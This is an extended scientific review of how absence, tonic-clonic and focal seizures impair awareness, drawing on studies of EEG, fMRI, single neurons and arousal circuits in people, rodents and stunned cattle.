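McCafferty, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased but diverse activity of cortical and thalamic neurons*, studied awake Strasbourg rats because anaesthetics can change both the firing of neurons and the results of brain scans. They first checked that the seizures disrupted behaviour. Fourteen rats learned to lick a spout for sugar water when they heard a tone. The rats responded to 88% of the tones between seizures and to 0.4% during them. The researchers kept the tone quiet because a louder one roused the rats and prevented seizures.

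The team then analysed recordings of 165 neurons in the touch area of the rats' cortex and 163 in the part of the thalamus connected to it. During absence seizures, average firing fell from 4.5 to 3.5 spikes a second in the cortex and from 13.2 to 9.1 in the thalamus, even though the EEG waves were very large.

McCafferty and colleagues explain the fall with a simple equation:

change in firing rate = (extra spikes during the EEG spike − missing spikes during the wave) × cycles per second

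Cells fired more than usual during each EEG spike and less than usual during each wave, with a net decrease on average. The cortical cells fired about one fewer action potential per second, and the rhythm ran at roughly seven cycles per second, so a typical cell lost only about one action potential every seven cycles.

Individual cells varied widely around the average. In the cortex, 37% of the neurons fired less throughout the seizure and 9% fired more. Another 28% had a brief peak at the onset, and 26% showed no obvious change in firing rate. The thalamus had the same four patterns, with 47% of its cells firing less and only 4% firing more. In all four groups, spikes became more evenly spaced during the seizure, even in cells whose average rate stayed the same.

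According to Crunelli and colleagues, single cells in the cortex and the relay cells of the thalamus stay silent through many cycles of a seizure, and a cell that is quiet in one seizure may be very active in another. The population still produces a volley on each cycle, much as an audience can clap a steady beat although each person misses some claps. In one strain of mouse, the activity of cells in the visual cortex became less correlated during seizures, while the EEG over the same area continued to show spikes. But Dulko and colleagues found synchronous firing in most brain structures in mice, so the synchrony is widespread but probably not uniform.

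The rats almost completely stopped responding, although firing fell only modestly. If that fall was enough to remove awareness, it must matter a great deal which cells stopped firing, because many hardly changed. This remains unsettled because the team did not compare single neurons between seizures that stopped the rats' behaviour and seizures that didn't.

McCafferty and colleagues also found that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, does not always match neuronal firing. In the rats' cortex, the fMRI signal and firing both decreased. In the thalamus, the signal increased while firing decreased, possibly because inhibitory synapses there were very active and using energy. The increased thalamic signal seen in scans of children may therefore not mean that neurons there are firing more.

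### Seizures that leave performance intact

Children sometimes keep responding during an absence seizure. In *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016) compared seizures in which children kept responding with seizures in which they stopped. They enrolled 93 patients aged 6 to 19 with absence epilepsy and recorded 1,032 seizures in 39 of them. The patients went without their medication for up to 48 hours beforehand to make seizures more likely.

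The researchers recorded EEG and fMRI together in the scanner, and recorded EEG with more electrodes (256) in separate sessions outside it. During the recordings, children watched letters appear on a screen once a second. In the easier task, they pressed a button for every letter, and in the harder one only for an X. Correct responses fell from 83% between seizures to 58% during them in the easier task, and from 84% to 36% in the harder one.

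In most seizures, children responded to nearly all the targets or to hardly any. The team therefore called a seizure "impaired" if the child responded to fewer than 25% of the targets and "spared" if the child responded to more than 75%. The fMRI comparison covered 205 seizures in 27 patients, and the dense EEG comparison covered 56 seizures in 10.

| Average measurement | Impaired seizures | Spared seizures |
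|---|---|---|
| Length | 7.9 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| fMRI change, default-mode network | 0.57% | 0.40% |
| fMRI change, task-positive network | 0.53% | 0.39% |
| fMRI change, sensory and motor areas and thalamus | 0.41% | 0.34% |
| EEG slow-wave power, front of head | 50 times baseline | 25 times baseline |
| EEG slow-wave power, middle of head | 35 times baseline | 13 times baseline |
| EEG slow-wave power, back of head | 42 times baseline | 25 times baseline |

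The default-mode network is a set of brain areas that are usually more active when a person is not busy with an outside task, and the task-positive network is more active when a person is concentrating on one. Both kinds of seizure involved the same networks, but the changes were larger in impaired seizures. EEG power grows with the square of a wave's height, so the two kinds differed less in wave height than in power. At the front of the head, the waves were about seven times their usual height in impaired seizures and about five times in spared ones.

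All the patients had absence epilepsy and all the seizures had the spike-and-wave rhythm, so neither the disorder nor the presence of the rhythm can explain why only some seizures stopped a child from responding. Guo and colleagues still found a difference in their fMRI analysis after allowing for seizure length, a more plausible explanation because a longer seizure has more time to disturb the brain. The differences also appeared early, with larger EEG waves at or just before the onset of impaired seizures and a larger fMRI signal about ten seconds before it.

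Differences between children are harder to rule out. Most of the analysis treated each seizure as separate evidence, so a child with many seizures counted many times. Among the 11 patients who had both kinds of seizure in the scanner, the fMRI changes were again larger in the impaired seizures, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dense EEG did show a difference within patients, but only three patients had both kinds of seizure during those recordings.

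The tasks also measured responsiveness rather than awareness. Pressing a button for every letter can become automatic, so a child might keep doing it with reduced awareness, and a child who stopped might still have seen the letters. The safest conclusion is that stronger discharges make children less able to respond, and that the rhythm's presence alone is not enough to do so.

### Whether the senses still reach the cortex

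Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through the thalamus to reach the cortex. An absence seizure might therefore block these signals, because relay cells caught up in its rhythm could not pass them on. Chipaux, Vercueil and colleagues tested this in *Persistence of Cortical Sensory Processing during Absence Seizures* (2013) by flashing a light twice a second at 13 children with absence epilepsy that drugs had not controlled.

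A single flash produces too small a response to see in the EEG, so the researchers averaged many responses. None of the children reacted to anything during the seizures or remembered the flashes afterwards. Yet all 13 showed a response over the visual cortex, at the back of the head. On average it was larger during seizures (18 microvolts) than between them (6 microvolts). The researchers also averaged randomly chosen stretches of EEG and found that the spike-and-wave rhythm was not producing a false response.

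They then used fine electrodes to record inside single neurons in the touch cortex of sedated Strasbourg rats while puffs of air moved the whiskers. A puff made a responsive cell fire 43% of the time between seizures and 37% of the time during them, not a significant difference. When a puff did not make the cell fire, it changed the cell's voltage more during seizures, by an average of 9.4 millivolts compared with 5.2 between them. One probable reason is that the rhythm left the cells more negative inside than usual, which pulled positive ions in more strongly at the synapses.

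If the thalamus had simply blocked the senses, these responses should have disappeared or become much weaker. Researchers also observed in the 1930s that a loud noise or a painful stimulus can end an absence, which would be difficult to explain if no signals were getting through.

But a signal can reach the cortex without having its normal effects there. *EEG-fMRI in awake rat and whole-brain simulations show decreased brain responsiveness* (2024) reports weaker responses to sensory stimulation during absences. This need not contradict Chipaux and colleagues, who looked mainly at early responses in the first cortical areas to receive the signals. *Unraveling seizure interruptions* (2026) says that sensory signals can still get through, much as they do in non-REM sleep, and that a stimulus's effect depends on whether it arrives during the spike or the wave.

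Chipaux and colleagues suggest that the next discharge may interrupt the brain's processing of a signal before the person can become aware of it. In older experiments, an electrical pulse to the touch cortex could stop people from noticing a stimulus delivered up to half a second earlier. In a child, discharges arrive three times a second, so the next one would always fall within that half second. The explanation fits this timing, but the flash experiment did not test it directly.

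A recent experiment may show where the brain loses the signal from a sound during a seizure. Sumsky, Ashmeade and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral unresponsiveness and impaired auditory event-related potentials in the anterior insula*, played tones to rats while recording from two brain areas. Responses in the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound, were not significantly weaker during seizures. In the anterior insula, which helps to pick out important events, a tone normally set off a series of waves that lasted as long as the tone. This pattern broke down during seizures. The waves also became weaker when the rats had drunk enough sugar water to lose interest in the tone, but the pattern kept its shape.

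Sumsky and colleagues conclude that the seizure disrupts a later stage of processing. The insula is a plausible place for this, but they recorded from only two areas, and others might have been disrupted too. Between seizures, the epileptic rats answered most of the tones even though their insula response was weaker than normal, so a weakened insula response does not by itself stop a rat from hearing and acting. The response rates in the paper match those of McCafferty and colleagues to the decimal point, even though the numbers of rats and tones differ, so it would be unwise to count the two sets of rates as independent evidence about behaviour.

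### People who stay alert during the rhythm

Spike-and-wave activity can also go on for a long time. In absence status, a seizure lasts at least half an hour and often hours or days, according to Bilo, Pappatà and colleagues (2014) in *The Syndrome of Absence Status Epilepsy*. *The clinical features and 18F-FDG-PET analysis of absence status epilepsy* (2025) lists clouded consciousness among the most common signs. But some people with prolonged or frequent discharges appear almost normal.

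*Distinct Behavioral and EEG Topographic Correlates of Loss of Consciousness in Absences* (Vuilleumier, Assal and colleagues, 2000) describes two such women, aged 66 and 58. Bursts of spike-and-wave lasting 2 to 15 seconds recurred, taking up about a sixth of one woman's recording and a fifth of the other's. Both women were alert, knew where they were, and did not know they were having seizures. They could count their breaths aloud with their arms held out, pausing only now and then.

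Careful video-recorded testing showed a narrower problem. During a burst, neither woman began a deliberate action or gave a considered answer. If the examiner asked a question or gave an instruction, the woman waited until the burst ended, often repeated the words, and then responded correctly. The 58-year-old could remember a string of five digits this way. The memory was fragile, and a stray word from someone else in the room could confuse the women.

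Vuilleumier and colleagues compared the women with two girls, aged 10 and 15, who had typical absences. The girls retained nothing from their bursts, not even a single digit. The researchers estimated from the EEG that the discharges were strongest near the midline of the frontal lobes in the women and further to the sides in the girls. They suggest that midline discharges interfere with starting an action, while discharges at the sides also interfere with holding information in mind. The evidence for this is limited to four people of very different ages and source estimates from only 20 electrodes.

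An eight-year-old girl had a more extreme EEG, with continuous spike-and-wave activity when her eyes were closed. Yet doctors found no change in her consciousness or behaviour, and she remained well over nine years of follow-up. But when she opened her eyes, the continuous rhythm was replaced by other slow waves and brief bursts of spike-and-wave. Her case is therefore weaker evidence about what happens when someone tries to look at and respond to something during a continuous discharge.

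These cases are strong evidence against the claim that the rhythm itself removes awareness. So are the spared seizures in the study by Guo and colleagues, and the 5% of seizures in which McCafferty's rats still licked for sugar water at least once. The two women answered only after the burst, so they may have taken in the words unconsciously and become aware of them only once it ended. But that explanation is strained, because they could also keep counting their breaths during a burst, and it would need independent evidence that they were unaware.

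### Comparing the explanations

Blocked input is the weakest proposed explanation. There is evidence that signals get through, and even if they didn't, their absence would explain too little. Someone in a dark, silent room can still think, count and remember doing so. The girls with typical absences stopped nearly everything they were doing and could recall nothing the examiner had told them, so more than their senses must have failed.

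The size of the discharge is a better predictor. Larger EEG waves went with worse performance in children and in rats. But size does not explain how the seizure interferes with awareness. A larger wave could mean that the rhythm has synchronized more neurons, leaving fewer available for other activity. It does not mean that the neurons fire too much, because in the rats they fired less.

The size of the discharge would then be a sign of how badly it disrupts large networks. This explanation fits the most evidence. Under it, sensory signals can reach the cortex and fail later, and the same rhythm can be harmless when it is weaker or affects less important areas. It also fits the idea that awareness needs coordination among brain areas, but neither EEG power nor the size of an fMRI change measures that coordination directly.

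Researchers also disagree about which networks matter. Guo and colleagues found stronger changes across nearly the whole brain and think the overall severity of the seizure matters most, but they could not exclude a special role for a particular region. Vuilleumier and colleagues give location a larger role. The thalamus is another candidate, and absences were the starting point for the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's theory that consciousness depends on structures deep in the brain. In Strasbourg rats, very short discharges that stay in the cortex and do not reach the thalamus have no visible effect on behaviour. But these discharges are also small and last less than a second, so the thalamus may not be the reason they have no visible effect.

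The last proposal is that the brain is already vulnerable before a severe seizure begins, as the early fMRI changes in children suggest. McCafferty and colleagues saw changes in rats over a longer period. Starting 40 to 60 seconds before the seizures, fast EEG activity weakened, slow activity grew and neurons gradually fired less. The rats also licked less and less, and had almost stopped by the time the seizure started. They may have been growing drowsy, which would fit earlier evidence that absences are more common when arousal is low.

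A vulnerable state could explain why some seizures are worse than others, but it can hardly be what removes awareness. The children in Guo's study still pressed the button at close to their usual rate just before the seizure. Their performance dropped sharply when the spike-and-wave rhythm began and recovered quickly when it ended.

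## Convulsive seizures: awareness lost while neurons fire intensely

Average firing in the cortex fell slightly during absence seizures in rats, so reduced brain activity could still explain the loss of awareness. That explanation is less plausible for tonic-clonic seizures, which begin with many neurons firing very fast. But a convulsing person cannot answer questions, so it is also harder to know what they experience. The most detailed recordings come from small patches of cortex in people whose seizures started in one place, and these may not be typical of convulsions that involve both hemispheres from the start.

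### From stiffening to silence

During a convulsion, electrical signals from the muscles hide the brain's activity on the EEG unless doctors have paralysed the patient with a muscle relaxant. *Electroencephalography in the Diagnosis of Genetic Generalized Epilepsy Syndromes* describes that hidden activity. The seizure usually begins with bursts of spikes and waves over the whole head. The EEG waves then become smaller for a few seconds, sometimes with a faint rhythm of 20 to 40 cycles a second, and the muscles stiffen (the tonic phase). A rhythm of 10 to 12 cycles a second follows, and its waves grow larger and slower while the stiffness lasts.

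Neurons seem to fire fastest near the start, when the EEG waves are still small. *Dynamic control of modeled tonic-clonic seizure states with closed-loop stimulation* cites human recordings in which firing rates were very high at onset and fell as the seizure went on. It also cites EEG measurements in which the waves were larger and more coherent during the jerking than during the stiffening before it. These findings come from different studies but are consistent, because neurons firing fast but out of step produce smaller EEG waves than neurons firing more slowly in step.

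The stiffening lasts about 20 seconds on average, according to *Ephaptic conduction in tonic–clonic seizures*. Breathing often fails, and the skin may turn bluish from lack of oxygen. Once the EEG rhythm has slowed to about four cycles a second, each cycle becomes a cluster of spikes followed by a wave, and the muscles begin to jerk. Beniczky and colleagues explain that in this clonic phase, the pauses between muscle contractions lengthen until the convulsion stops. The EEG similarly breaks up into bursts separated by very weak activity.

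Researchers have at least two explanations for the change from stiffening to jerking, and both could be right. A widely accepted theory is that inhibition gradually returns and breaks the continuous discharge into an oscillation. In a computer model by Beverlin and colleagues, neurons slow down because their synapses weaken and the cells adapt to rapid firing, and this slowing changes how well they synchronise.

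When the jerking stops, the EEG often goes nearly flat. *Sudden Unexpected Death in Epilepsy* defines this suppression as an amplitude below 10 microvolts and reports that it follows 27 to 82% of tonic-clonic seizures. Whether it occurs is related to the length of the tonic phase, when the person is not breathing, but not to the length of the whole convulsion. Slow waves then return, and faster ones gradually replace them until the normal rhythm is back.

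There is less evidence about blood flow in each phase. Brain scans have shown increased activity in the frontal and parietal association areas during tonic-clonic seizures. *Brain Mechanisms of Altered Consciousness in Generalised Seizures* (Seri, Brazzo and colleagues, 2011) reports that generalised seizures disrupt the default-mode network and activate the thalamus and connected areas of cortex. Such scans usually infer activity from blood flow or blood oxygen, which change too slowly to separate the stiffening from the jerking.

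People typically lose consciousness in the tonic phase, when neurons fire at or near their highest rate, and stay unconscious for a time after the jerking ends. In the clonic phase, bursts of firing alternate with near silence, and the average rate falls. During the suppression afterwards, the cortex produces very little activity, much as in a deep faint. Only the tonic phase is therefore strong evidence against the idea that more activity means more awareness, and even there a defender of the idea could say that awareness needs a moderate amount of activity.

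A lack of oxygen is unlikely to remove awareness at the start of a convulsion. The blood still holds a normal amount of oxygen when the muscles stiffen, and even people who breathe pure nitrogen do not black out at once. Later in the convulsion, low oxygen could well deepen or prolong the unconsciousness.

### How synchronous a seizure is

Doctors have traditionally described seizures as "hypersynchronous", meaning that huge numbers of neurons fire together. This description is based largely on the EEG. Netoff and Schiff (2002) instead studied pairs of neurons in slices of rat hippocampus that a drug had made prone to seizure-like discharges. The pairs were less synchronised during the discharges than at other times.

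Recordings from inside the human skull show a similar fall on a much larger scale. Schindler, Bialonski and colleagues (2008), in *Evolving functional network properties and synchronizability during human epileptic seizures*, analysed 100 seizures in 60 patients being assessed for epilepsy surgery. All began focally, and some spread to both hemispheres. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had measured how closely the signals from different electrodes matched at each instant. During the first half of a seizure, this match stayed about the same or weakened, and it weakened mainly in seizures that spread to both hemispheres. It then strengthened until the seizure stopped. One likely reason for the early fall is that the discharge reaches different areas at different times, so two areas can both be firing hard without being in step.

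The later study allowed for these delays. In each window of two and a half seconds, the researchers compared every pair of channels at a range of time lags and linked the pairs whose best match exceeded a threshold. They then calculated how well a network with that pattern of links could hold all its parts in step:

S = λmax ÷ λmin

Both values come from a matrix that records which channels are linked. λmin gets smaller when only a few links join separate clusters, and λmax tends to rise with the total number of links. A large S means that global synchrony would be less stable. S was highest in the middle of the seizures, mainly because λmin had fallen, and dropped again before they ended. Schindler and colleagues suggest that the rising synchrony may help to stop a seizure. They also allow for a passive explanation of the mid-seizure split, in which the best-connected areas fire until they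 are exhausted and then fall silent, which fragments the rest of the network.

S describes how easily a network could synchronise, not how synchronised it is, so the earlier analysis is more direct evidence. Other groups have found a similar pattern. Kramer, Eden and colleagues (2010), in *Coalescence and fragmentation of cortical networks during focal seizures*, report that overall synchrony changed only weakly. One large group of linked areas dominated at the start and again just before the end, but broke into smaller groups in between. *Multilayer brain networks can identify the epileptogenic zone and seizure dynamics*, which covers 39 seizures, reports that synchrony between the zone that generates the seizures and areas that surgeons later left in place dropped early and midway through the seizures, and that widespread synchrony appeared at the end.

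Espinoso, Leguia and colleagues (2024), in *The part and the whole*, measured how synchronized the brain's signals were during two seizures from each of 16 patients, then repeated the calculation leaving out one recording channel at a time. Channels in the zone where the seizure began increased the overall synchrony on average, while channels elsewhere reduced it.

These studies all concern focal seizures, in patients who had electrodes only where doctors had reason to put them. There is less evidence on generalised convulsions, but it does not suggest extreme synchrony across the brain. *Seizure Detection and Network Dynamics of Generalized Convulsive Seizures* reports weaker coupling between the thalamus and the areas it exchanges signals with. It also cites earlier magnetic brain recordings in which global synchrony rose less in generalised motor seizures than in absences. This is a problem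 for the view that long-range synchrony causes the loss of awareness, because convulsions disable people far more than absences, during which some children keep pressing a button.

Some experiments do show a large rise in synchrony. Takeshita and Bahar found one in *Synchronization analysis of voltage-sensitive dye imaging during focal seizures*, where they started seizures in rats by injecting a drug into the cortex and tracked the tissue's voltage with a fluorescent dye. But the dye shows a small, continuous area of cortex, whereas the human studies compare places that may be centimetres apart. Neighbouring tissue can be in step while distant areas are not, so "hypersynchronous" is a fair description of some local discharges and of the last part of many seizures, but it is misleading for a whole seizure across the whole brain.

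In a seizure that becomes a convulsion, the person can be unconscious both while distant brain areas are out of step and later, when they are in step. Neither too much synchrony nor too little can alone explain the loss of awareness in both stages. The coordination account can, because areas that act independently and areas that all do the same thing are both uncoordinated. But if any level of synchrony can count as failed coordination, measuring synchrony cannot test the account.

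### What single human neurons do

For *Single-neuron dynamics in human focal epilepsy*, Truccolo, Donoghue and colleagues (2011) placed a 4-by-4-millimetre array of 96 fine electrodes in the cortex of four patients. They followed 35 to 149 neurons through each of eight seizures, making 712 recordings in all. In 45% of these, the neuron fired more than usual during the seizure, and in 10% it fired less. Some neurons stopped firing for 20 to 30 seconds while others in the same patch sped up.

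To measure this variety, the researchers divided the variance of the neurons' spike counts in each second by their average. If four neurons each fire five times, the result is zero. If two fire ten times and two stay silent, the average is still five, but the result is now five. In some seizures this ratio rose fivefold after onset, then fell as the seizure went on and the cells behaved more and more alike. In three of the four patients, most of the recorded cells then stopped firing almost at once and stayed quiet for 5 to 30 seconds.

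These varied firing patterns also recurred from one seizure to the next. In two patients who each had two seizures within about an hour, each neuron's firing followed much the same course in both, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.72, compared with 0.45 and 0.16 for randomly chosen stretches between seizures. Diamond, Chapeton and colleagues (2024), in *Focal seizures induce spatiotemporally organized spiking activity in the human cortex*, found something similar on a shorter timescale in five men. Each discharge set off a burst of spikes that ran through the local neurons in a highly consistent order. The firing in a seizure is therefore varied but ordered, and its repetition leaves the brain less able to respond to anything new.

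Three of Truccolo's patients had their electrodes 2 to 4 centimetres outside the zone where the seizure began. The fourth had them inside it, but perhaps not at the exact starting point. The electrodes probably also missed the deeper cells that may start the discharge, and neurons at the centre of a seizure could fire more uniformly. Sere, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity of ictal firing during generalized seizures in the awake cortex*, also found mixed changes in firing, but in rodents during absence seizures. Truccolo and colleagues did not compare seizures that removed awareness with seizures that spared it, so their results don't show which part of the neurons' activity matters for awareness.

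### Recovery, and seizures under anaesthesia

The silence after a seizure probably has a chemical cause. Heavy firing lets sodium into neurons, and the pumps that remove it speed up. Each pump cycle moves more positive charge out of the cell than in, so the inside becomes more negative and the cell fires less easily. In the computer model from *Focal seizures are organized by feedback between neural activity and ion concentration*, this effect lasted about 90 seconds. Estimates of its duration from the EEGs of patients with focal seizures range from 17 seconds to two minutes, depending on the method.

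People often stay confused after a seizure even once their neurons have started firing again. Merricks, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Single unit action potentials in humans and the effect of seizure activity*, recorded single neurons in cortex that a focal seizure had fully taken over. The cells began firing again soon after the seizure ended, so the researchers attribute the problems that follow to the network rather than to individual cells. This supports the coordination account better than the silent period does, because normal function is still missing after activity has returned. But a confused person may well be having experiences, so the finding bears more on impaired thinking than on absent awareness.

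Poor blood flow is another possible cause of the confusion. According to *Study of effect of nimodipine and acetaminophen on postictal symptoms*, brief seizures in the hippocampus of laboratory animals cut local blood flow by about half for more than an hour, because the vessels narrowed. Scans of patients with epilepsy showed similar local reductions in blood flow an hour after a seizure, and longer seizures produced larger reductions.

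Losing half the normal blood flow is probably not enough to silence the cortex. In the baboon experiments, the cortex stopped responding only at a considerably lower flow. The reduced flow also lasts far longer than the flat EEG, so it may explain an hour of poor thinking better than it explains a minute of electrical silence. However, flow could fall further in some parts of the brain than in others.

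Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on human convulsions. Doctors give the patient, usually someone with severe depression, a general anaesthetic and a muscle relaxant, then pass a brief current through the head to start a generalised seizure. They know exactly when the seizure will begin, and the relaxant keeps most muscle activity out of the EEG. The EEG goes through much the same stages as in a spontaneous convulsion, from fast spikes to slower spike-and-wave complexes and then, in many patients, suppression. According to the same paper, the EEG during recovery changes as it does in people recovering from a loss of blood supply to the brain.

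The anaesthetic makes ECT much less useful for studying awareness. The patient is already unresponsive when the current is switched on, so nobody can observe the seizure removing awareness. The drug may also still be acting when the patient wakes, and anaesthetics slow the EEG even without a seizure. Comparing these patients with others who had the same anaesthetic without a seizure would help separate the drug's effects on recovery from the seizure's, but it would not show what a seizure does to someone who is awake when it starts.

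The blood-flow explanation is easier to test in ECT patients. If nimodipine, which widens blood vessels, keeps blood flowing normally after the seizure and patients become clear-headed sooner, narrowed vessels probably contributed to their confusion. If blood flow improves but the confusion doesn't, something else must be causing it.

### Movement on both sides of the body

People can remain aware during a seizure that stiffens or jerks both sides of the body, even though they may look unconscious. Beniczky and colleagues point out that many areas of the cortex represent both sides of the body, so a focal seizure in one of them can move both arms without spreading through the whole brain. A well-known example is the supplementary motor area, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. A seizure there can stiffen the limbs on both sides while the person hears what people say and remembers it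 later.

Myoclonic absence seizures are a more striking case because the discharge involves both hemispheres. The person's arms rise and jerk about three times a second, in time with the spike-and-wave activity. Some patients lose all awareness and responsiveness during these seizures, but others keep both, so a generalised discharge strong enough to drive the muscles does not always remove awareness.

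This doesn't mean that people are usually aware during a full tonic-clonic seizure. But loss of awareness seems certain partly because the League's classification makes impaired consciousness a feature of generalised tonic-clonic seizures, so a patient who stayed aware throughout would probably receive a different diagnosis. The ordinary tests of awareness are also weak here, because a convulsing person cannot respond and may forget what they experienced.

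The period just after the jerking is more informative, because the muscles are no longer convulsing, yet the person typically still does not respond. Temporary weakness after a seizure might explain some of these cases, but it would not usually affect the whole body. Given the widespread discharge and the lack of any memory, unconsciousness is by far the most likely explanation for this unresponsiveness, though the movements alone would not show that the person was unconscious.

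### Electrical stunning at slaughter

Slaughterhouses rely on a similar inference about animals. Most Western countries require workers to make animals unconscious before cutting their throats. One method is to pass a current through the head, which causes a large seizure with stiff and convulsive phases. Zivotofsky (2023), in *A review of the DTS*, cites figures of 31 to 90 seconds for how long the animals stay unconscious.

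The review mainly concerns Diathermic Syncope, a newer system that heats the brains of cattle with microwaves. Its developers say it makes the animals faint. Zivotofsky, who considers whether Jewish law would permit the system, argues that the cattle do not faint, because it does not appear to reduce blood flow to the brain. They have a seizure instead. The developers use the seizure as part of their evidence that the cattle feel nothing, and an earlier paper on the system inferred insensibility from seizure-like patterns in the EEG.

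In the later of two trials, researchers treated 20 cattle and judged 17 of them insensible. These animals collapsed, stopped breathing rhythmically, flicked their eyelids and went through stiff and convulsive phases, as they would after an electrical stun. The EEG showed seizure-like activity in all but three of the treated cattle. Together, these signs are reasonable evidence of unconsciousness, because people with the same combination do not respond and remember nothing afterwards, and the cortex and thalamus of cattle are organised in a broadly similar way to ours.

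The EEG pattern alone is much weaker evidence of lost awareness. Some people can keep counting their breaths during spike-and-wave activity, and an animal with rigid muscles could not show that it was in pain. A more convincing case would need a discharge across both hemispheres, a suppressed EEG afterwards, and no reaction to a painful stimulus once the convulsion had ended and the animal could move again.

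Even a reliable sign of unconsciousness would not show whether an animal was conscious in the seconds before the sign appeared. The cattle in the microwave trial took a median of 5 seconds to collapse, and one took 19. Some arched their backs and tensed their necks after 2 or 3 seconds, when they may still have been able to feel. Cattle stunned with a captive bolt, which strikes the skull, collapsed in less than a second. Electrical stunning is also meant to work almost instantly, but Zivotofsky notes that operators cannot always produce the right conditions, so some animals may never have the kind of seizure that is taken as a sign of unconsciousness.

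## Focal seizures: how a local discharge disables distant brain areas

A person can lose awareness in a focal seizure even when much of the cortex takes no part in the discharge. *Seminars in epileptology* describes a 34-year-old woman whose seizures start near the front of the left temporal lobe. She feels something rising in her stomach and her heart speeds up. Then she stares, chews and swallows, and her consciousness is impaired. Her doctors offered to remove the front part of that lobe.

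People are as aware after this operation as they were before, although their memory or ability to find words may suffer. Even the patient known as H.M., whose surgeon removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes in 1953, was plainly conscious, though he could hardly form new memories. Yet seizures in this part of the brain alter consciousness in 60 to 80% of people with temporal lobe epilepsy, according to El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity*. If people can be aware without this tissue, its failure during a seizure can't fully explain the change in consciousness, so the seizure must also be disturbing other areas.

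### Two explanations and what they predict

Hal Blumenfeld and colleagues at Yale think the seizure suppresses the systems that keep the cortex awake. These are groups of cells in the brainstem, thalamus and base of the forebrain that send signals to wide areas of cortex. Under this "network inhibition hypothesis", the seizure spreads from the temporal lobe to inhibitory cells deeper in the brain, which then quieten the arousal systems. The frontal and parietal cortex falls into a state like deep sleep, even though the seizure never reaches it.

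Fabrice Bartolomei and colleagues in Marseille think the seizure synchronizes the temporal lobe, the thalamus and the parietal cortex so strongly that these areas cannot process anything else. El Youssef and colleagues connect this idea to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when distant brain areas share it.

If the seizure removes awareness by suppressing arousal, the frontal and parietal cortex should show slow waves and fire less, the arousal cells should also fire less, and stimulating those cells should restore awareness while the seizure continues. If synchrony is the cause, signals from the thalamus and parietal cortex should become more closely related as awareness declines, and weakening that relation should improve awareness, whether or not cortical activity resembles sleep.

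### Slow waves far from the seizure

Some patients have electrodes inside the skull for days before epilepsy surgery so that doctors can find where their seizures start. Dario Englot, Blumenfeld and colleagues (2010) used recordings from such electrodes to study 63 temporal lobe seizures in 26 patients, and judged from video whether each patient was responsive. When responsiveness was impaired, slow waves of one or two cycles a second appeared over the frontal and parietal cortex on both sides. These waves were much weaker or absent when patients stayed responsive. The fast seizure activity was also more likely to reach the opposite temporal lobe in seizures that impaired responsiveness, so these seizures may simply have been more severe.

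Electrodes in patients cannot reveal much about the chemistry behind the slow waves, and most earlier experiments on rats used light anaesthesia, which prevents behavioural testing. In *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model*, Sieu, Singla and colleagues (2024) made behavioural testing possible by training thirsty mice to lick a spout when they heard a sound. The researchers then triggered seizures with a weak current in the hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of the temporal lobe that is essential for forming memories. They discarded any seizure that spread to the orbitofrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain where they were recording.

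The mice responded to all 730 sounds played before the seizures. During the seizures, they responded to 166 sounds within a second and missed 140. Across 225 seizures in 26 mice, the animals responded to every sound in 72 seizures, to none in 37, and to only some in 116. As in patients, slow waves accompanied worse performance. Slow-wave power in the orbitofrontal cortex rose to about five and a half times baseline in seizures that abolished responses, and to a little over twice baseline in those that spared them.

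The slow waves did not seem to be seizure activity spreading from the hippocampus. The combined firing of cells near the electrode rose and fell with the local slow waves more often than with the hippocampal discharge. It also alternated between bursts and pauses, as it does in deep sleep. On average, it fell modestly, to 19% below its level before the seizure. So when a focal seizure removes awareness, the amount of activity also changes, with neurons in the temporal lobe firing intensely and those in the frontal cortex firing less.

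Sieu and colleagues also measured acetylcholine, a chemical messenger that helps keep the cortex awake, using a protein that glows more brightly when acetylcholine binds to it. The signal dropped during seizures that stopped the mice from responding, but not during seizures in which they still responded. The brief release of acetylcholine after each sound was also related to whether the mouse responded to that sound.

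The slower change matches behaviour less well over time. In the mice whose seizures impaired their responses, the acetylcholine signal was considerably lower in the 30 seconds after the seizure than during it. But mice in general responded better in those 30 seconds, answering 216 sounds and missing 51. The sensor may lag behind the real level, and the average during the seizure includes a short rise at the start. Unless these explain the mismatch, low acetylcholine cannot be the only reason a mouse stops responding.

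### From the hippocampus to the nucleus basalis

The frontal cortex gets most of its acetylcholine from the basal forebrain, which includes a group of cells called the nucleus basalis. The Yale group thinks the seizure reaches these cells through the lateral septum, a relay near the middle of the brain. The hippocampus excites the lateral septum, which mostly inhibits the cells it connects to.

The proposed circuit takes two routes from the septum to the nucleus basalis. In the direct route, septal cells release GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, in the nucleus basalis. In the indirect route, they inhibit the paratenial nucleus, a small part of the thalamus that normally excites the nucleus basalis with glutamate. The nucleus basalis therefore receives more inhibition and less excitation.

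In *Lateral septal inhibition of nucleus basalis through direct and indirect pathways*, Liu, Sieu and colleagues (2025) measured each part of this circuit in awake mice running on a wheel, again excluding seizures that had spread to the cortex.

| Measurement | Change during seizures | Seizures (mice) |
|---|---|---|
| Firing signal, lateral septum | up 19% | 17 (10) |
| Firing signal, paratenial nucleus | down 8% | 10 (7) |
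| GABA signal, nucleus basalis | up 0.30 standard deviations | 48 (10) |
| Glutamate signal, nucleus basalis | down 0.35 standard deviations | 42 (7) |
| Slow-wave power, orbitofrontal cortex | up to nearly six times baseline | 82 (16) |
| Running speed | from 20.9 to 13.6 centimetres a second | 49 (15) |

All the changes are in the direction the hypothesis predicts. GABA also rose in the paratenial nucleus, but the figures printed for it are identical to those for the nucleus basalis, including the margins of error, so one set may be a copying mistake. To find out which septal cells took part, the team used mice whose neurons become permanently marked when they are strongly active. Slices of septum from mice that had seizures contained about 251 marked cells each, compared with 42 in controls, and 65% of the marked cells were GABA-releasing.

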